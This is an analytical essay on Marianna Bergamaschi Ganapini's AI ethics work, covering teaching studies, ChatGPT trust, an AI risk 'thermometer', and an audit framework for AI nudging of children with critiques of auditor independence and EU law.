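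Role-play also has some early support. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) had 45 science and engineering undergraduates discuss a technology with AI participants that had different ethical outlooks. The students identified who the technology would affect, wrote reviews of it in an assigned role, and then looked for problems and solutions. The researchers report a positive effect on ethical sensitivity. The exercise resembles Panai's, but an AI system moderates it, which might let one teacher run many groups at once. But the study was designed to evaluate that system, not to compare role-play with lectures.

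Ethics teaching in general seems to raise people's confidence, but it may also increase their faith in technical solutions. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a computing ethics or professionalism course felt better able to deal with ethical issues (a standardized coefficient of 0.30, where zero means no association). They were also somewhat more likely to hold "techno-solutionist" beliefs (0.17), for example that computing can solve any problem with enough resources. The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference. Still, the second result is a reason to be cautious about exercises that always end with students fixing the product, since sometimes it shouldn't be built at all.

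The gains may also fade. Abdalla and colleagues describe two studies by Horton and others, who added ethics modules to technical computing courses. One module raised students' interest and confidence, but taking several in the same semester did not raise confidence further. Scores fell between semesters and recovered after another module. This fits McClean's advice to consider building ethics into other training, because people can easily treat a separate ethics course as someone else's job.

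It is much less clear whether any of this changes behaviour. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form, yet most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. One respondent said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The survey can't show that the teaching failed, because it had no comparison group without ethics teaching. But it suggests that Mytka is right about pressure, and that some of that pressure comes from needing an income, which a course can do little about.

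### ChatGPT and misplaced trust

In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many teachers worried that students would use it to write their essays. In *Is ChatGPT for everyone?* (2023), Ganapini, Pamela Lirio and Andrea Pedeferri argued that concerns about plagiarism and passive students were mostly misdirected, and compared them to earlier alarm about Google and Wikipedia. Lirio is a professor of industrial relations at the Université de Montréal, and Pedeferri is an instructional designer who taught at Union College.

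They argued that the real danger was misplaced trust. ChatGPT wrote fluently and sounded professional, but it did not check facts, and users could not tell how it worked or whether it was reliable. They compared relying on it to asking a newly landed alien for directions to the metro. Students could use it to gather their thoughts or find the right words, but should not treat it as a source of knowledge unless they could check its answers. They also worried that large technology companies, whose staff do not reflect the diversity of their users, were deciding which products deserved attention and money.

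This was a sensible early response, and its warning about fluent but false answers was right. Its claim that a chatbot could not yet do research, think deeply or build arguments has aged badly, since current systems can search for sources and construct good arguments. Students now have to judge which answers to trust and when, which is harder than remembering not to trust the tool. The advice to check facts was always least useful to beginners, who often don't know enough to notice that something is wrong.

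Ganapini and her co-authors were probably too quick to dismiss the worry about passivity. The experiment with Turkish high school students is evidence against their view, and Ganapini's own 2025 essay on capability erosion expresses a similar concern.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a compulsory introductory programming course at a large public university in North America. Students took one of four versions of a lab on the ethical use of AI for learning, then a follow-up test on paper, without AI, about six weeks later. Brief instruction improved "learning-oriented prompting", or asking a chatbot for help in ways that support learning. Such lessons address the passivity that the 2023 column made light of, but students who ask good questions can still believe wrong answers.

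## How does she think ethical principles can be put into practice?

Ganapini thinks organizations should find the parts of an AI system that they don't understand or control, add safeguards there, and have independent auditors check those safeguards against specific criteria. People trained in ethics should then judge the questions that the audit can't settle. Most of the detail comes from her work outside MAIEI, as a visiting fellow at a university lab, a fellow of the auditing non-profit ForHumanity and co-founder of the consultancy LogicaNow.

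### Why principles are not enough

In her first teaching column, Ganapini cites the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt to help explain why her students found high-level principles hard to apply, though his own argument is mostly about institutions. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) reports that at least 84 initiatives had published principles or similar statements for AI, and that many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

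He doubts that this approach will work as well in AI as it has in medicine, for four reasons. Doctors broadly share the aim of helping the patient and have a formal duty to do so, while developers in private companies answer mainly to shareholders. Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often after scandals, but AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition. Hospitals have tested ways of applying principles day to day, such as ethics committees, whereas researchers have tried the equivalent methods for AI mostly in universities. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, but a software engineer can usually keep working even if a professional body expels him.

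Suppose two banks promise that their lending algorithms will be fair. One interprets fairness as applying the same income threshold to everyone, and the other as approving similar shares of men and women. On Mittelstadt's view, their agreement about fairness doesn't justify either rule, because each step from a principle to a requirement involves a new moral choice that needs its own defence. Operationalizing a principle, or turning it into something an organization can follow and others can check, is therefore more than a technical job.

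He also cites research showing that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organization makes it part of its culture and enforces it. His remedies include independent ethical audits and licences for developers of high-risk AI. Ganapini has worked mainly on audits and risk assessment.

### A thermometer for risk

As a visiting fellow at the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab in 2023, Ganapini set out to build a step-by-step tool for companies. According to Union College's *Bergamaschi Ganapini Awarded Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab Visiting Fellowship*, she wanted to know how organizations can identify the risks their AI poses to people and society and find practical ways to reduce them. She planned to combine ethical theory with existing work on AI audits. Most risk assessments follow a system through its design and production, which she thought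 tied them too closely to one technology. She planned to look instead at the wider situation in which people use the system.

The fellowship appears to have produced no tool or paper under the project's title. The lab did fund a paper she wrote with Enrico Panai, the data ethicist she had interviewed about teaching, but apparently through a separate award.

The closest thing to the planned tool is LogicaNow's AI Risk Compass, which she described on Pondering AI in 2024. She credited the idea mainly to Panai, who draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work on information. The Compass may have no connection with the fellowship.

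Ganapini compares the tool to a thermometer, which can show that you should call a doctor but not what is wrong with you. The tool gives a company a number for how much the company doesn't know about the system, its environment and its relation to users. This is described in Pondering AI's episode notes as a macro-level assessment. Engineers can do the assessment without knowing any ethics, and specialists can then look for particular harms.

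Ganapini uses video games as an example. As a child she played on a coin-operated machine, and when she lost, the game ended and her money was gone. Today a child can spend hours on an online platform with strangers, one of whom may be an adult pretending to be someone else. Ganapini says an open environment isn't harmful in itself, and the child may learn from people unlike him. But far more can go wrong without the company knowing. In her view, a company that adds features it hasn't tested is responsible for not knowing what can go wrong.

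The wide view can reveal problems that narrower tests miss. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may show that a chatbot's answers are harmless, but not whether some users will misunderstand them. In a research summary for MAIEI, also titled *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, Ganapini (2023) adds that several low risks can combine into a high one.

That summary defines risk in the ordinary way, as the probability of causing harm. In the interview, risk means how many factors nobody controls, so a product can be low-risk in this sense and still be likely to cause harm. For example, a games company may have tested dozens of countdown timers and know exactly which one makes twelve-year-olds spend the most. Because the company understands and controls that feature very well, a tool that measures the unknown could give a low reading while children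 lose their money. Ganapini says clearly that the tool can't identify harms, but a company with a low reading may never bring in anyone to look for them. It would be safer to use the tool to decide where to look first, and to look for harms whatever the reading.

### Who should judge?

In an interview on Pondering AI, Ganapini recommended that organizations set up an "empowered" ethics committee that includes people trained in ethics, anthropology and sociology as well as engineers. She complained that many organizations' committees have no ethicist. She also wanted clearer standards for who counts as an ethicist, as there are for doctors.

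A qualification might keep out people who know nothing about ethics or the relevant law. But two well-trained ethicists can still disagree about whether parents should see a teenager's messages, and a qualification wouldn't settle which of them is right. It also wouldn't protect an ethicist who could lose her job for objecting to a profitable product. Ganapini doesn't say whether an "empowered" committee should be able to stop a launch, which is probably the most important thing to know about it.

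Legal compliance, trust, reputation and conscience all seem to her valid reasons for companies to take an interest in ethics, although she worries about "ethics washing", or using ethics for show. Her clients are mostly large organizations, especially banks and telecom companies, and she fears that smaller ones won't be able to afford the safeguards. She said that the return on investing in ethics is very difficult to quantify beyond avoided fines and lawsuits, which is more cautious than her claim in the 2025 essay that companies will see higher returns.

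### From a child's autonomy to an auditor's test

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. Making organ donation the default is a standard example. People can still refuse, but far more become donors than in countries where they have to opt in.

Ganapini and Panai's *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) is about nudges that an AI system tailors to each user of a social network or video game. Some systems select which human-designed nudges to show and when. Others generate their own nudges from patterns in users' behaviour, so a system built to keep people online may start nudging them in ways nobody intended.

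Suppose a social network's AI learns that a 13-year-old girl is more likely to make her profile public if it asks her late at night and mentions that her friends have already done so. The principle at stake is her autonomy. Ganapini and Panai argue that teenagers have less settled values and less self-control than adults, and so find nudges harder to resist. It seems to follow that the network shouldn't exploit this to get her to give up her privacy. The framework turns that norm into questions and says what evidence an auditor should use to answer each. These are the most relevant:

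| Question for the auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the system allow nudges that lead a child to lower her privacy settings? | Testing the product |
| Is profiling off by default, unless the company has examined and justified it? | Testing the product |
| Does the AI create nudges for individual children on the fly? | Code, design and functionality |
| Has an ethics committee approved a catalogue of the designed nudges? | Risk assessment and internal documents |
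| Does the screen show when nudging is in progress? | Testing the product |

To answer the first question, an auditor might open accounts as children of different ages, use them at different times of day, record every prompt about privacy and compare the prompts with the catalogue. If the late-night message appears on screen but not in the catalogue, the company has probably lost track of what its system is doing. The framework works best here because the requirement is clear, few people would object to it and a company can fail the test.

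The on-screen signal is less convincing. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas challenge the common view that a nudge must be transparent to be easy to resist. Transparency is also probably not enough for children. A girl who lacks the self-control to stop playing won't gain it from a red light in the corner of the screen. An auditor can easily confirm that the light comes on, but it would be more useful to test whether children who see it stop playing any sooner.

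The last question in the framework is whether nudges favour the child's best interests, which include safety, health, family relationships, privacy and the freedom to form their own views. These interests can conflict. If a 15-year-old boy is reading about sexuality at midnight, an alert to his parents may get him to sleep earlier but reveal something he had good reason to keep private. The framework recommends testing the product here too, but testing can't settle how much privacy a 15-year-old should have from his parents.

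Ganapini and Panai try to avoid such disputes by not relying on a specific ethical theory. They hope to achieve "moral neutrality" through what they call moral inertia. On Pondering AI, Ganapini gave the example of a message telling a child who has spent five hours on a screen that it's time to move. She said the system isn't necessarily doing any good, but it is doing less harm. That aim is modest and sensible, but it isn't neutral, because someone still has to decide what counts as harm. In her MAIEI summary, Ganapini follows John Stuart Mill and defines harm as the violation of key interests and rights. Another auditor might give more weight to parents' authority and judge the midnight alert differently.

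### Could a company pass and still do harm?

An audit could become an exercise in paperwork. Mittelstadt notes that professionals often treat codes of ethics as checklists, and an audit framework is a long checklist. Of the 94 questions in this one, 22 call for testing the product and eight for looking at code or logs. The other 64 rely on documents such as policies, contracts and training manuals. When a company records its ethical decisions, the auditor should judge the quality of its reasons "not ethically but procedurally". A company could therefore satisfy that criterion with a bad reason, as long as it documented the reason carefully.

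Ganapini and Panai anticipate some of this. They want auditors to check when a company adopted its ethical framework, because adopting one suddenly after a scandal may be ethics washing. They also ask whether an outsider has assessed what employees learned from ethics training, since attending a course may not be enough. Giving the product tests priority would be a better protection, because good paperwork then couldn't make up for a failed test. The framework has no such rule because it doesn't yet score companies or rate their risk. Ganapini and Panai present it as groundwork for a full audit and acknowledge that its value in practice has yet to be shown.

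The framework calls for independent auditors but doesn't say who should choose them or how to keep them independent. An auditor who is paid by the company she audits and hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and more reason if she also sells the company training or advice. Ganapini's own position illustrates the problem, since LogicaNow sells training and advice and uses its risk tool with clients. There is no evidence that this has influenced her judgement.

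Legal rules on independence are probably the best answer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It excludes auditors who have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. Such rules would stop a firm from advising a platform on its nudges and then auditing them a few months later, though they don't remove the temptation.

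Measurement is a harder problem because, as Mittelstadt warns, people may oversimplify ethical questions so that a computer can handle them. Ganapini would presumably reply that her thermometer measures only what a company doesn't know and leaves ethical judgement to specialists. That works as long as the specialists get a real say. But a busy executive may prefer a single number to a committee's long disagreement and use the number in place of ethical judgement, which Ganapini never intended.

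### Law and standards

Ganapini is agnostic about how far the law should restrict the nudging of adults, since the same technique might get someone to go to the gym. The EU's AI Act already bans certain manipulative techniques whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. Both bans have applied since February 2025. In 2024, Ganapini told Pondering AI that manipulation would be hard to prove, because people may not know that a system influenced them. Audits could help, because a catalogue of nudges and a record of what each child saw would give a regulator something to examine, even if the company's answers about ethics were worthless.

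Standards could make such records routine by specifying what companies should keep and what auditors should ask for. When the framework came out in 2023, a working group of the European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 had a project on AI-enhanced nudging, with Panai as co-convenor. Ganapini and Panai thank Laurence Devillers for sharing part of their work with that group. UNC Charlotte lists Ganapini as a member of JTC 21 but doesn't describe her role on the committee, and it is unclear whether any European standard includes part of the framework.
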